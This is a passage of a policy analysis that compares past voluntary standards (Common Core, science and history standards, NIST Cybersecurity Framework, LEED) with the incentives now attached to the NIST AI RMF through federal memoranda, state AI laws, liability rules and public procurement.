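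Loewus (2015), in *Updated Map*, noted that a few states had adopted the science standards quietly, probably to avoid a dispute like the one over the Common Core. Quiet adoption had only postponed the Common Core's troubles, but it seems to have done no such harm to the science standards. One likely reason is that federal law required states to test reading and mathematics every year from third to eighth grade, but science only once in each of three stages of schooling. Science scores therefore mattered far less when states judged schools and teachers, and parents had fewer occasions to notice a change.

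The lack of federal grants was only one of several differences between the science standards and Common Core. The science standards also had no common deadline, less testing and more room for states to rewrite them. They are stronger evidence that a national standard can spread without a revolt than they are that federal money causes one.

The AI RMF leaves similar room for adaptation, but a legal reward for following it could reduce that room, because an agency or court would then have to judge each adapted version.

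### History standards condemned before anyone adopted them

The national history standards began with support from both parties. Their preface, published by UCLA, traces them to a 1989 summit at which President George H. W. Bush and the nation's governors planned national education goals. The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency then led by Lynne Cheney, had already paid for a centre at UCLA to study history teaching, as a timeline in Education Week shows. In 1992 the centre won the job of writing the standards, which cost more than $2 million in federal money. The finished volumes appeared in autumn 1994.

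No state had to use the national history standards. The Goals 2000 act of March 1994 provided for a council to certify good national standards, but states could adopt, change or ignore whatever it certified. Albert Shanker, who led the American Federation of Teachers, emphasised this freedom in a column, *Debating Standards* (1995). The council did not yet exist, but he thought the history standards would probably have failed its review anyway.

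The Senate acted without waiting for a review. On 18 January 1995 Slade Gorton, a Republican from Washington state, proposed an amendment that would have forbidden certification of the standards and stopped federal funding for the centre's work on them. In his speech, Gorton called the standards "ideology masquerading as history" and accused them of neglecting George Washington and the Constitution while mentioning McCarthyism 19 times (Congressional Record, 1995). Senators weakened the amendment to a non-binding statement of opinion, passed it by 99 votes to 1 and attached it to a bill that would make it harder for Congress to impose unfunded requirements on states. Two days later, the Senate also agreed to a separate resolution on the standards (Congressional Record, *Daily Digest*, 1995).

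Some of the criticism was misleading. Diegmueller (1995) pointed out in *Senate Approves Resolution Denouncing History Standards* that the document referred to the Constitution 177 times, so Gorton's claim could only have been true of the 31 headline standards. Gary Nash, who directed the project, told the Daily Bruin (1995) that 95% of the criticisms rested on deliberate misrepresentation. That figure is hard to accept, because some supporters of national standards also disliked these. Shanker, for instance, objected that they described the Cold War as "swordplay" between two powers, as if the sides were morally equal.

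Gorton argued that the standards would influence teaching even though they were voluntary. He said that about 10,000 copies were already in circulation, and that publishers would use the first national guide to history teaching as a draft for their next textbooks, whether or not the council approved it. A school district could then end up teaching from standards it had never heard of. Companies could make a similar complaint about the AI RMF if customers and courts began to expect them to follow it, because declining would then put them at a disadvantage that no legislature had voted for.

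The standards survived in a shorter form. In 1995 the Council for Basic Education, a non-profit, convened a panel to review them, according to the American Historical Association (1997), one of some thirty groups that had contributed to the standards. The reviewers judged them flawed but worth saving. The 1996 edition cut 663 pages to 225, largely by removing the suggested classroom activities, according to Education Week. Diane Ravitch, an education official under Bush and one of the reviewers, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Standards for Teaching History Unveiled--Again* that most of the grounds for criticism had gone. Cheney, the standards' most prominent critic, thought them better but still slanted. In 1996 Congress abolished the certifying council, which had never begun work.

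This opposition came before adoption, so it is not strictly a backlash. But it shows that a voluntary standard can cause a national political fight even when nobody has been offered anything to adopt it. The federal government was still involved, since it had paid for the writing and a federal body might have endorsed the result. The case therefore shows that other causes can be enough without an adoption incentive, but not how much of the opposition was to federal sponsorship and how much was to the content. The content seems to have mattered more, since Gorton had voted for Goals 2000 and said he favoured national standards.

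### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

The Cybersecurity Framework, also by NIST, is the AI RMF's closest relative and has a similar structure. The original version had five functions: Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how it gradually gained legal force:

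- In 2013 President Obama signed Executive Order 13636, which told NIST to write a framework for companies that run critical infrastructure such as power grids.
- In 2014 NIST published it, and Congress passed a law that confirmed NIST's role and kept the framework voluntary.
- In 2016 the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security rearranged the annual security audits of federal agencies around the five functions. This needed no new law or order.
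- In 2017 President Trump's Executive Order 13800 required agencies to use the framework. They had 90 days to report how they were doing so, and a poor report could endanger their technology budgets.
- Contractors then followed, and states including Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut and Utah wrote the framework into safe harbours for companies that suffer data breaches.

The safe harbours are affirmative defences, so a company has to prove it qualifies. Suppose hackers steal patient records from a clinic in Ohio, and the patients sue the clinic for careless security. The clinic can defend itself by proving that its security programme reasonably conformed to the NIST framework or another listed standard. If it had no such programme, it cannot use the defence, but it faces no separate penalty.

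Liu credits the smooth transition mainly to binding only agencies that already answered to the president, while leaving private companies free to ignore the framework. Agencies also had a head start that states lacked under Race to the Top. An earlier law had given each agency a security official and an annual audit, so agencies did not have to create new posts, and auditors had been using the framework's categories for about a year by the time of the 2017 order.

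The subject also helped. Hacking hurts both companies and their customers, so a company usually has its own reasons to follow sound security advice. The framework changed nothing households could see and did not involve an issue on which the parties had fixed positions. Obama ordered it and Trump extended it, which made it hard for voters to identify it with either party.

The cybersecurity framework did, however, face opposition before it was written. In 2012 the Senate failed to pass a cybersecurity bill after the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill's supposedly voluntary standards would turn into regulation. Obama's order for the framework followed six months later. Business opposition helped shape a framework that businesses could accept, and this early bargaining may be one reason so little opposition came afterwards.

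Federal suppliers complained more when the requirements became specific. Defence contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information have to follow a different NIST publication, SP 800-171, which contains more than 100 detailed requirements. The Defense Department later planned to have outside assessors check compliance. Small contractors protested about the cost, and in 2021 the department scaled back the plan so that many of them could assess themselves. Liu's account of contractors following the framework doesn't mention that much of the pressure on them came from this stricter publication.

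### Whether cybersecurity is a model for AI

Liu argues that the government could repeat this process for AI because it is again a major customer. The argument is mainly about a June 2026 executive order that asks companies to submit advanced models for voluntary government review before release, but it applies equally well to the AI RMF. Agencies could adopt the framework, auditors could check whether they follow it, and contracts could require suppliers to follow it too.

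The argument is persuasive for federal agencies. The government can bind its own agencies without asking Congress, and gradual steps through existing audits seem less likely to cause a revolt than one deadline. The spread to private companies would be harder to reproduce. Liu says that companies adopted the cybersecurity framework because federal audits and budgets centered on it, but gives no figures for private use before and after 2017. Fear of breaches, insurers' questions and customers' demands could have produced the same growth. An AI company that sells mostly to private customers could also decline federal work.

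AI also lacks some of the conditions that kept cybersecurity standards from becoming controversial. A stolen database is plainly a failure, but experts still disagree about how to measure many AI risks. The interests of organizations and the people they affect also conflict more. A data breach hurts a clinic as well as its patients, while an employer may save money by using a CV-ranking tool that treats some applicants unfairly, and may never learn who they were. The AI RMF has also become partly partisan since the White House gave instructions to remove its references to diversity.

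The cybersecurity framework also did not become hard law in the sense of Liu's title. It is still voluntary for most private companies. An executive order and a budget memo made it binding within the government, but a later president could withdraw them, and the state laws offer companies protection for using the framework without requiring them to use it. It is a good model for getting agencies to use a standard and for rewarding companies that choose to, but a weaker one for making reluctant companies change their behaviour.

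### The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights

Liu contrasts cybersecurity with a privacy initiative that failed. In 2012 the Obama administration published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which listed seven rights people should have over their personal data. Companies and other groups were to negotiate voluntary codes of conduct based on it, and the administration said from the beginning that it wanted Congress to put the rights into law.

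A 2015 draft bill would have let the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, enforce the principles. Industry called it a burden on innovation. Consumer groups said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. No member of Congress introduced it.

Liu's explanation is that the government had no comparable leverage over the companies concerned. It could make its own agencies follow a security framework, but it was not Facebook's customer and did not fund Google's technology budget. This is probably part of the answer, but the two projects also had different aims. The privacy bill would have placed a duty on companies across the economy, and nobody tried to do that with the Cybersecurity Framework. If someone had, the attempt might well have failed too, as the 2012 Senate bill had.

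Like the Common Core, the draft also had opponents on both sides, though they stopped it before it became law. The consumer groups had a particular reason to oppose preemption, because people in states with strong privacy laws would have lost protection. A federal AI law that rewarded companies for following the AI RMF and overrode state rules would draw the same combination of opponents.

### Green building and the producers who objected

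LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design) is a rating scheme run by the U.S. Green Building Council, a private non-profit. A building earns points for features such as low energy use, efficient plumbing and responsibly sourced materials, and is rated Certified, Silver, Gold or Platinum depending on its total. Private developers use the rating to attract tenants. Public procurement also helped LEED spread, as many states and cities required it for their own buildings. In 2010 the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the federal government's property, raised its minimum for new buildings and major renovations to Gold.

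The timber industry objected that LEED gave credit for certified wood only if the Forest Stewardship Council had certified it, because many American landowners used rival schemes, such as the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. Chemical and plastics producers objected to a new version of LEED that would reward builders for avoiding certain substances and choosing products with disclosed ingredients. In 2012 the American Chemistry Council and other trade groups formed a coalition to oppose it.

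Four states restricted LEED in public construction. Governors issued executive orders in Maine in 2011, Georgia in 2012 and Alabama in 2013, and Mississippi's legislature passed a law in 2013. These measures required any green standard for state buildings to treat the main forest certification schemes equally, which LEED did not do at the time. Private owners in all four states could still use LEED.

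The federal response was milder. In the defence authorisation act for 2012, Congress restricted military spending on LEED Gold and Platinum ratings, with exceptions such as projects where the rating added no cost. In October 2013 the GSA advised federal agencies that they could use either LEED or Green Globes, a competing system that the timber industry preferred. LEED lost its privileged position, but the GSA continued to require LEED Gold for its own projects into the 2020s.

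The Green Building Council also compromised. In 2014 it agreed to work with the American Chemistry Council, and in 2016 it opened a trial route that let wood from the rival forestry schemes earn credit. The opponents had mostly wanted their products to count, so they had less reason to keep fighting once they had a competing system and some changes to the rules.

The opposition to LEED is probably the best guide to how companies would oppose an AI procurement condition. Producers who stood to lose sales organised it, and they went to governors and agencies without first winning over the public. An AI developer whose products did badly under a required test might do the same, and ask the government to accept a more favourable standard as an alternative. The Texas safe harbour already accepts frameworks similar to the AI RMF, which removes one motive for such a campaign but creates a risk that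 companies will choose the least demanding framework that qualifies.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Incentive | Adopters | Main opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next Generation Science Standards (2013) | No federal reward | States | Critics of the climate and evolution content; some reviewers who thought the science too thin | Slow spread, with many adapted versions; no known repeal by 2019 |
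| National history standards (1994) | None for adoption; federal money paid for the writing | None when the Senate voted | Senators of both parties and conservative critics | Condemned 99 to 1; shortened and reissued in 1996 |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework (2014) | Federal audits and budgets, contracts, then state safe harbours | Federal agencies, contractors and other firms | Business groups before the 2013 order; some contractors over stricter rules | Binding on agencies from 2017, voluntary for most firms |
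| LEED (2000) | Public construction requirements and market demand | Governments and private developers | Timber, chemical and plastics producers | Restricted in four states; federal use continued alongside a rival |

The history standards met fierce opposition even though they offered no reward for adoption, while the Cybersecurity Framework met little opposition despite budget pressure on agencies. An incentive is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a political fight, but it could still make one more likely.

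What the opponents stood to lose explains more of the pattern. Coal-state legislators objected to a claim about the climate, senators to an account of American history, and timber companies to a rule about wood. In the science and LEED cases, changing the disputed part allowed the rest to go ahead. Grants mattered most when they left no time for such changes, as with the Common Core.

These cases cannot prove the point, because they differ from one another in far more ways than there are cases. The adopters range from state school boards to property developers, and the disputes come from three decades. The cases are also well known partly because of how they turned out, and a random sample of voluntary standards would include many that nobody fought over or even used. Cases that drew little public attention leave fewer records, so the Cybersecurity Framework may have met more resistance than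 its reputation suggests.

A stronger test would hold the standard constant and vary the reward. State data-breach laws come close, because some states protect companies that follow the Cybersecurity Framework and others do not. Researchers could compare how many companies in each group of states used the framework before and after the laws passed, and check whether anyone later tried to repeal the protection.

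## Laws and contracts: how AI frameworks came to carry incentives

The AI RMF carried no reward or penalty when NIST published it in January 2023. That began to change in October, when President Biden told federal agencies to build on it, and from 2024 several states wrote it or similar standards into their AI laws. The legal effect varies widely. In Texas, following the framework can help a company defend itself, while Colorado's original AI act required some companies to follow it or something similar. Federal agencies had to follow rules that borrowed from the framework, but were only advised to use the framework itself.

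### Biden's executive order

Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register (2023) printed in full, used the AI RMF in several of its instructions, including these three:

- NIST had 270 days to write a companion to the framework for generative AI. This became the profile of July 2024.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, had 150 days to set minimum practices for agencies whose AI affects people's rights or safety. The order drew these practices partly from the framework. They included checking the quality of data, looking for discrimination, telling people that an agency is using AI, and letting a human reconsider decisions that go against them.
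- The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to add the framework, "as appropriate", to safety guidelines for companies that run critical infrastructure.

The Biden administration planned to make all or part of the infrastructure guidelines mandatory, which would have turned a voluntary framework into a legal duty for private companies. White House officials had to coordinate agencies' work on this within 240 days of the guidelines' completion. If the department finished the guidelines on time, that period ended in late December 2024. President Trump revoked the order when he took office on 20 January 2025, according to a note in CounselStack's copy of the federal code. Businesses that suspect voluntary standards will become regulation, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce did with cybersecurity in 2012, could fairly cite this order.

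The order also directly required developers of the most powerful models, initially those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report to the government on their training, security and safety tests. The legal basis for this requirement was the Defense Production Act, a law about supplies for national defence, and it applied whether or not a developer used the AI RMF.

### The 2024 rules for agencies and suppliers

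OMB published *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, the day it was due. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days, and most had to publish a yearly list of their uses of AI. Under the strictest rule, agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply the memo's minimum practices to AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it.

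Suppose an agency had bought software that flags benefit claims as possible fraud, and its officials relied mainly on those flags when they stopped payments. The agency first had to write an impact assessment covering the software's purpose, the people it could hurt and the quality of its data. It then had to test the software in conditions close to real use. If the vendor would not share the code, the agency could run cases through the software and study the results. Someone who had not worked on the software had to review the evidence, and the agency had to keep monitoring the software, with a human review at least once a year. If the agency could not do all this by the deadline, it had to stop using the software.

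OMB could give an agency up to a year longer to comply, and an agency's own AI officer could waive a requirement that would raise risks overall or seriously obstruct critical work. Intelligence agencies did not have to follow the practices, and M-24-10 did not cover national security systems.

The AI RMF had a minor role. OMB encouraged agencies to take further practices from it, and from other sources such as international standards, when the minimum practices did not cover a risk. An agency could comply in full without using the framework. M-24-10 mentioned grants, the mechanism that spread the Common Core, only in a footnote. OMB encouraged agencies to consider adding the minimum practices to their criteria for awarding federal money, but did not require it. Unlike Race to the Top, this suggestion came with no sum of money and no deadline.

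The rules reached suppliers through their contracts. In September 2024, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), or M-24-18, required agencies to identify every contract for AI that affected rights or safety by 1 November and bring those contracts into compliance by 1 December. That gave agencies 68 days, about as long as Race to the Top gave states to consider the final text of the Common Core, though agencies had known about the practices themselves since March.

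Agencies had to consider what information they needed from a vendor, such as the source of the training data, the system's known limits and its accuracy for different demographic groups. If they needed any of it to comply with the rules, they had to require it in the contract. They also had to test systems on data they chose themselves, which, where practicable, the vendor should not be able to see. A vendor that already followed the AI RMF would have found these demands easier to meet, since much of the paperwork overlaps. But a vendor only had to supply the evidence, and could produce it by any method.

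### What the Trump administration kept

A second Trump order told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). In April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) and M-24-18 with *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025). The White House announcement, which appears in the Benton Institute's *Fact Sheet*, presented the new memoranda as a fundamental shift from the previous administration.

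The rules changed less than the announcement suggests:

| Subject | 2024 memoranda | 2025 memoranda |
|---|---|---|
| AI under the strictest rules | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI |
| If an agency cannot comply | Stop using the AI, unless it has a waiver or extension | Stop or pause its use |
| Public record | Yearly list of uses, with waivers and reasons | Yearly list of uses, with waivers and reasons |
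| Testing of purchased AI | On the agency's own data, hidden from the vendor where practicable | On the agency's own data, which the vendor should not see |
| Accuracy for demographic groups | Agencies must consider asking vendors for it | M-25-22 does not list it |
| Copyrighted training data | Contracts must address disclosure | M-25-22 has no such term |
| The AI RMF | M-24-10 encourages agencies to draw on it | M-25-22 does not name it |

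The National Law Review reports that agencies must still train people to oversee high-impact AI and offer remedies or appeals to those it affects. The main addition to the purchasing rules was a policy of buying American AI where the law allows.

The practices that came partly from the AI RMF mostly outlasted a change of president, but the purchasing rules no longer recommended using the AI RMF, and several terms about discrimination were also removed. Similarly, support for common school standards was higher when pollsters left out the name "Common Core". The AI RMF's name had never been prominent in the federal memoranda, though, so nobody needed to remove it to save the content.

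The Advancing American AI Act, which became law in 2022, helps to explain the continuity. It directs OMB to make sure that agencies' AI contracts match OMB's guidance on using AI, so the new administration could rewrite the purchasing rules but had to have some. Both 2025 memoranda could also build on a Republican precedent, the order on trustworthy AI in government that Trump signed in December 2020.

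Suppliers had little time to adjust to these changes. The part of M-24-18 that covered ordinary AI contracts began to apply to new tenders on 23 March 2025, and OMB withdrew the memorandum eleven days later. Its replacement, M-25-22, applied only to tenders issued from 30 September, so neither memorandum's contract terms covered ordinary AI tenders issued in the six months between. This leaves only a short, interrupted period for studying how federal purchasing rules affected suppliers. The Cybersecurity Framework had a much steadier introduction.

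### Five states and five kinds of legal weight

Several states wrote the AI RMF into their laws even though no federal grant rewarded them for doing so, and later bills borrowed from earlier ones. Fryc compares five state laws, which give the same kind of outside standard quite different effects. In these laws, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system, such as an employer using hiring software.

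| State | Whom the provision covers | Role of outside standards | What a company gains by following them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Developers and deployers | The law names the AI RMF and accepts other recognised frameworks | An affirmative defence |
| Colorado, original act | Deployers, with the defence open to developers and others too | Deployers must have a risk programme in line with the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework | It meets the duty and gains a defence against the state attorney general |
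| California | Developers of frontier models | Developers must publish whether and how far they use such standards | Something to report, but no defence |
| New York | Developers of frontier models | Developers must disclose how they "handle" such standards | Something to report, but no defence |
| Montana | Deployers of AI in critical infrastructure | Deployers must have a risk policy that considers such standards | Help in meeting the duty |

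Colorado went furthest because its 2024 act combined a duty with a reward. It was also the first American state to require a risk programme based on such standards. Fryc reports that a state working group's 2026 draft revision removed all references to outside standards. A draft is weaker evidence than a final statute, but this one shows that the negotiators did not think the references worth keeping. The group was rewriting the whole act, and a reference to a risk framework has little purpose once the duty it supports is gone, so the removal does not show that anybody objected to NIST's practices.

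Lighter uses of standards were also spreading. Early in 2026, legislators in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont were considering bills that would protect companies from product liability claims if they followed recognised standards. To qualify, developers would have to test and audit their systems, then send the state attorney general a data sheet on each system. It would cover the system's intended uses, training data and foreseeable risks, and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. Deployers would need only a risk management framework that drew on outside standards.

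Most of the pending bills do not settle which outside standards qualify. A New York bill is an exception because it would let the attorney general name standards besides the AI RMF. A Washington bill would presume that a company complied with the law if it followed the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. Either approach would give companies more certainty, but would also make the exact wording of a NIST document matter much more to people who want to change the law. NIST can now revise the AI RMF without much effect on anyone's legal position. If a state presumes that companies following the framework are obeying the law, every revision could change what conduct is legal, and groups that now ignore NIST's drafts would have reason to fight over them.

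### The same company in each state

Suppose a large company has trained its own frontier model. It uses the model to rank job applicants in all five states and to help run a power station in Montana. Investigators find that the rankings favour younger applicants. The company has followed the AI RMF and kept good records.

If Texas brought a claim under its AI act, the company could offer its records as part of a defence. It would have to prove that it had followed the framework and met the act's other conditions. If it did, it would win that claim even if the rankings had been skewed.

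Under Colorado's original act, the records would show that the company had the risk programme the law required and would support a defence against the attorney general. Under the working group's draft, the company could still show its records, but the court would have no reference to the AI RMF to help it decide how much weight to give them.

The California and New York provisions on standards instead concern what a developer has disclosed, so the company would violate them if it had failed to explain how it used the AI RMF. An honest explanation would satisfy those provisions, but discrimination laws would still apply to the rankings.

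Montana's law would apply to the power station but not to the rankings, because hiring is not critical infrastructure. The company would need a risk policy for the station and would have to consider outside standards in writing it, which is easier than having to follow them.

Suppose the company had ignored the AI RMF and every similar standard. In Texas it would lose only a possible defence. In California it could say openly that it did not use such standards. Under Colorado's original act it would have broken the law regardless of its rankings. Colorado's version is the only one of the five that comes close to a mandate, so it is the most likely to provoke organised opposition from companies. The other four mostly involve paperwork or optional help.

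### How courts can use a voluntary standard

Companies may also need to follow the AI RMF in states whose laws never mention it. A person who sues a company for negligence has to show that it owed them a duty of care and did not take reasonable care. Industry standards can be evidence of what was reasonable. Fryc quotes a South Carolina court that called such evidence "often highly probative", and a federal court in Florida that accepted advisory guidelines as evidence but noted that they were not conclusive.

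In the hiring case, a rejected applicant's lawyer might call an expert to explain that the AI RMF advises testing before use and at intervals afterwards. If the employer had never tested its software, a jury could treat that as carelessness. An employer with test results would have a good defense. But the AI RMF sets no limit on skew, so it would be little help in deciding whether an employer who found skew and kept using the software had acted reasonably.

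In product liability cases, by contrast, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective or came without an adequate warning. People suing chatbot companies have begun to make these claims, and Fryc expects AI to qualify as a product. Most states, though not all, also let companies present industry standards as evidence in these cases. Fryc's view that following the standards could be "dispositive" in most such cases seems too strong, because a court can admit evidence without treating it as decisive.

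Following a standard can also protect a company from punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct. Fryc cites exceptions in which manufacturers met industry standards but resisted a safer design to save money, knew about a remaining danger without warning anyone, or knowingly put people at risk. If a company writes down what could go wrong, as part of the AI RMF's Map function, and then ignores those risks, it will have created a record of what it knew. That record could leave it more exposed to punitive damages than if it had never looked for the risks.

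Judges apply this pressure one case at a time, so opponents have no grant to refuse or clause to repeal, and little to organise against. Companies that dislike the pressure would have to ask a legislature for protection from lawsuits.

### Counting users of the frameworks

We can't tell from these laws how many organisations have changed what they do. NIST doesn't certify organisations against the AI RMF, and "using" it could mean anything from citing it in a policy to working through every subcategory. A useful survey would include a definition of the term, its sampling method and its response rate. Without those details, a claim that 40–60% of Fortune 500 companies use the AI RMF shouldn't count as evidence. Adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to count because auditors issue certificates, though a certificate may cover only part of a company's work.

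Studies of public purchasing cover fewer organisations but in more depth. They show what happens when a government buyer asks an AI company for the kind of information these frameworks recommend.

### What seven cities could get from vendors

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Five of the cities could not build their own AI, so nearly everything depended on what they bought and on what terms.

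A formal purchase gives a city several chances to ask questions. It publishes a request for proposals, a committee scores the replies, and lawyers negotiate a contract. Some cities had added AI questions and contract terms from templates by the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments that share such material. The trouble was that AI often arrived by other routes:

- Staff could buy cheap tools with a government payment card, or sign up for free ones, because purchases below a certain price needed no tender.
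- A city could join a contract that another government had already negotiated, often without adding terms of its own.
- Companies, foundations or universities sometimes donated the software.
- Vendors added AI features to products that the city already used.

Tools acquired without a tender were not subject to the new AI questions. The price rules exempt cheap purchases from tender on the assumption that they are safe, which is more reasonable for simple goods like pencils than for AI. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have given residents' information to the vendor.

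Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities without a formal tender. They relied on what employees told them rather than a count of purchases, so the exact share is unknown. The lack of formal tenders is still a serious problem for anyone hoping to spread a framework through procurement, because tender conditions don't apply to tools acquired without a tender.

When cities did ask questions, many vendors refused to answer, often saying the information was proprietary. Cities asked for accuracy figures for different demographic groups, whether the training data included copyrighted work, and whether the vendor would train its models on the city's data, and at least some vendors refused each request. Some vendors were helpful. A drone company explained where its system was inaccurate, and the city wrote its rules of use to avoid those places.

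A city's own rules affected whether its AI reviewers could block a purchase. One employee, whom the study calls Rebecca, worked in a city where every AI purchase had to pass an AI review. When a vendor called basic performance figures proprietary, she stopped the purchase. Reviewers elsewhere could only advise, and their colleagues sometimes bought the product anyway. Cities also found it hard to drop software they already depended on, even when they disliked its new AI features.

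The study can't show whether the federal rules worked, because OMB's memoranda do not bind cities and the interviews ended before the December 2024 deadline. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts, and large cities are over-represented. Smaller ones probably have even less bargaining power. The federal government buys far more and could press harder, but its conditions, too, have force only if it is prepared not to buy.

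### What vendors say about themselves

The GovAI Coalition's main tool is the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions about how a system works, what data went into it and how well it performs. More than 300 public bodies and hundreds of vendors have used it, according to *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). The form is voluntary and only a few years old, but vendors have a commercial reason to complete it. They generally have to submit one to join the coalition or sell to its members, and the coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable list.

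The researchers collected 39 completed forms and scored them on a three-point scale. Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms receiving the top score in that category. Twenty-two forms received the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that its data came from "proprietary methods", and another wrote that its model had learned from tens of thousands of images but didn't say what the images showed.

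Vendors were no better at reporting performance. In 21 of the forms the vendor gave no results, although most of these vendors named a measure they might have used. Others gave a figure with too little explanation to be useful. A claim of "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" means little unless the buyer knows which questions the vendor tried and who judged the answers. No vendor reported a test on publicly available data, so a city could not repeat a test or compare two products fairly.

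Interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies help explain the gaps. Many vendors saw the form as an advertisement. Because it was public, competitors and lawyers could read it too, and a frank account of a product's weaknesses could only lose them sales. Some government staff did not want technical detail, and others doubted they could interpret it. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that the forms work better as the start of a conversation, in which a buyer can ask about whatever the vendor has left vague.

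These vendors chose to submit a form, so they were probably more open than average. The researchers scored how much information each vendor gave but did not check whether it was true. Both points suggest that the scores overstate how much accurate information vendors generally give.

The FactSheet is a different document from the AI RMF, but a reward for following the AI RMF would rely on the same kind of evidence. A company seeking a safe harbour, or a supplier trying to meet a contract condition, has a strong incentive to describe its practices favourably. If officials accept these descriptions without checking them, many companies could quickly claim to follow the framework while changing very little. They would also have little reason to oppose a condition they could meet with a well-written form. If suppliers do not object to a condition, that may therefore be more because it demands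 little than because they support it.

### From incentives to duties

As one response, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent experts examine the leading AI companies' safety and security, with access to confidential information. They argue that public disclosure alone cannot create justified trust, because companies have good reasons to keep some details secret and outsiders are right to doubt companies that assess themselves.

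The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, auditors see more confidential material and examine the whole organisation. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company at the fourth level.

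Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing, with the strongest ones for uses such as health and defence. They also propose a safe harbour for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established best practices, a different group from the one Texas protects. It would not excuse a developer whose product had hurt someone.

An audit condition would be harder to satisfy with paperwork than the FactSheet is, so companies would be more likely to resist it. A government could reduce that resistance by starting with high-risk products and giving suppliers time to prepare. It would also need enough qualified auditors, and the proposal lists a shortage of them among the main obstacles.

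Representative Ted Lieu's 2026 bill would instead require federal agencies to use the AI RMF. Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced a similar bill in 2023, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Unlike OMB's memoranda, a statute would stay in force under a new president unless Congress repealed it.

The bill would demand less than OMB already has in one respect. The AI RMF sets no limit on risk, so an agency could use it faithfully and still keep a dangerous system. OMB's M-24-10 barred agencies from using AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. A law that made the AI RMF binding would need a similar limit to stop an agency from using such a system. Lieu's bill, too, will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

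## The record of opposition to AI conditions, 2023 to 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave opponents of AI conditions a specific policy to oppose. Since then, Republican politicians have objected to the cost and ideology of federal AI rules, suppliers have resisted contract terms they thought they could not meet, and state governments have resisted federal attempts to stop them from regulating AI. Parents and teachers, who drove much of the revolt against the Common Core, have played little part. Opponents have rarely made the AI RMF their main target.

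### Republican objections to Biden's rules

The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that called for AI systems free from ideological bias.

The platform combined two complaints that lead to different policies. People who think AI rules are too burdensome should want fewer of them. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, made this complaint in April 2025, when the White House (2025) announced new rules on how agencies use and buy AI. He blamed agencies' slow adoption of technology largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing. People who think the rules promote the wrong values, however, may accept just as many rules if the content changes.

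The dispute over fairness was about values. Biden's purchasing rules told agencies to consider asking vendors how accurate their systems were for different demographic groups. Supporters of such tests see them as a way to find mistakes. If a CV-ranking tool scores equally qualified women below men, nobody will know without comparing the groups. Critics suspected that developers would pass the tests by adjusting a system's answers until the groups came out equal, regardless of the facts.

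### The order against "woke AI"

Trump turned the complaint about values into purchasing policy on 23 July 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order presents diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a threat to reliable AI. It cites one model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when asked for pictures of them, and another that would not produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races.

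The order covers large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Agencies may buy only models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admits uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality means that a model does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

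Trump's order acknowledges the tension with his party's dislike of AI regulation. It says federal officials should be "hesitant" to regulate how privately sold models work, but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. A company can therefore sell any model to private customers, but to get federal business it must accept the principles in its contract. If the agency ends that contract because the company broke the principles and did not fix the problem, the company pays to remove the system.

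OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, turned the order into instructions for agencies on 11 December. New contracts for language models had to include the principles from that day, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies were also to amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The Energy Department issued an acquisition letter on the principles in May (DOE, 2026).

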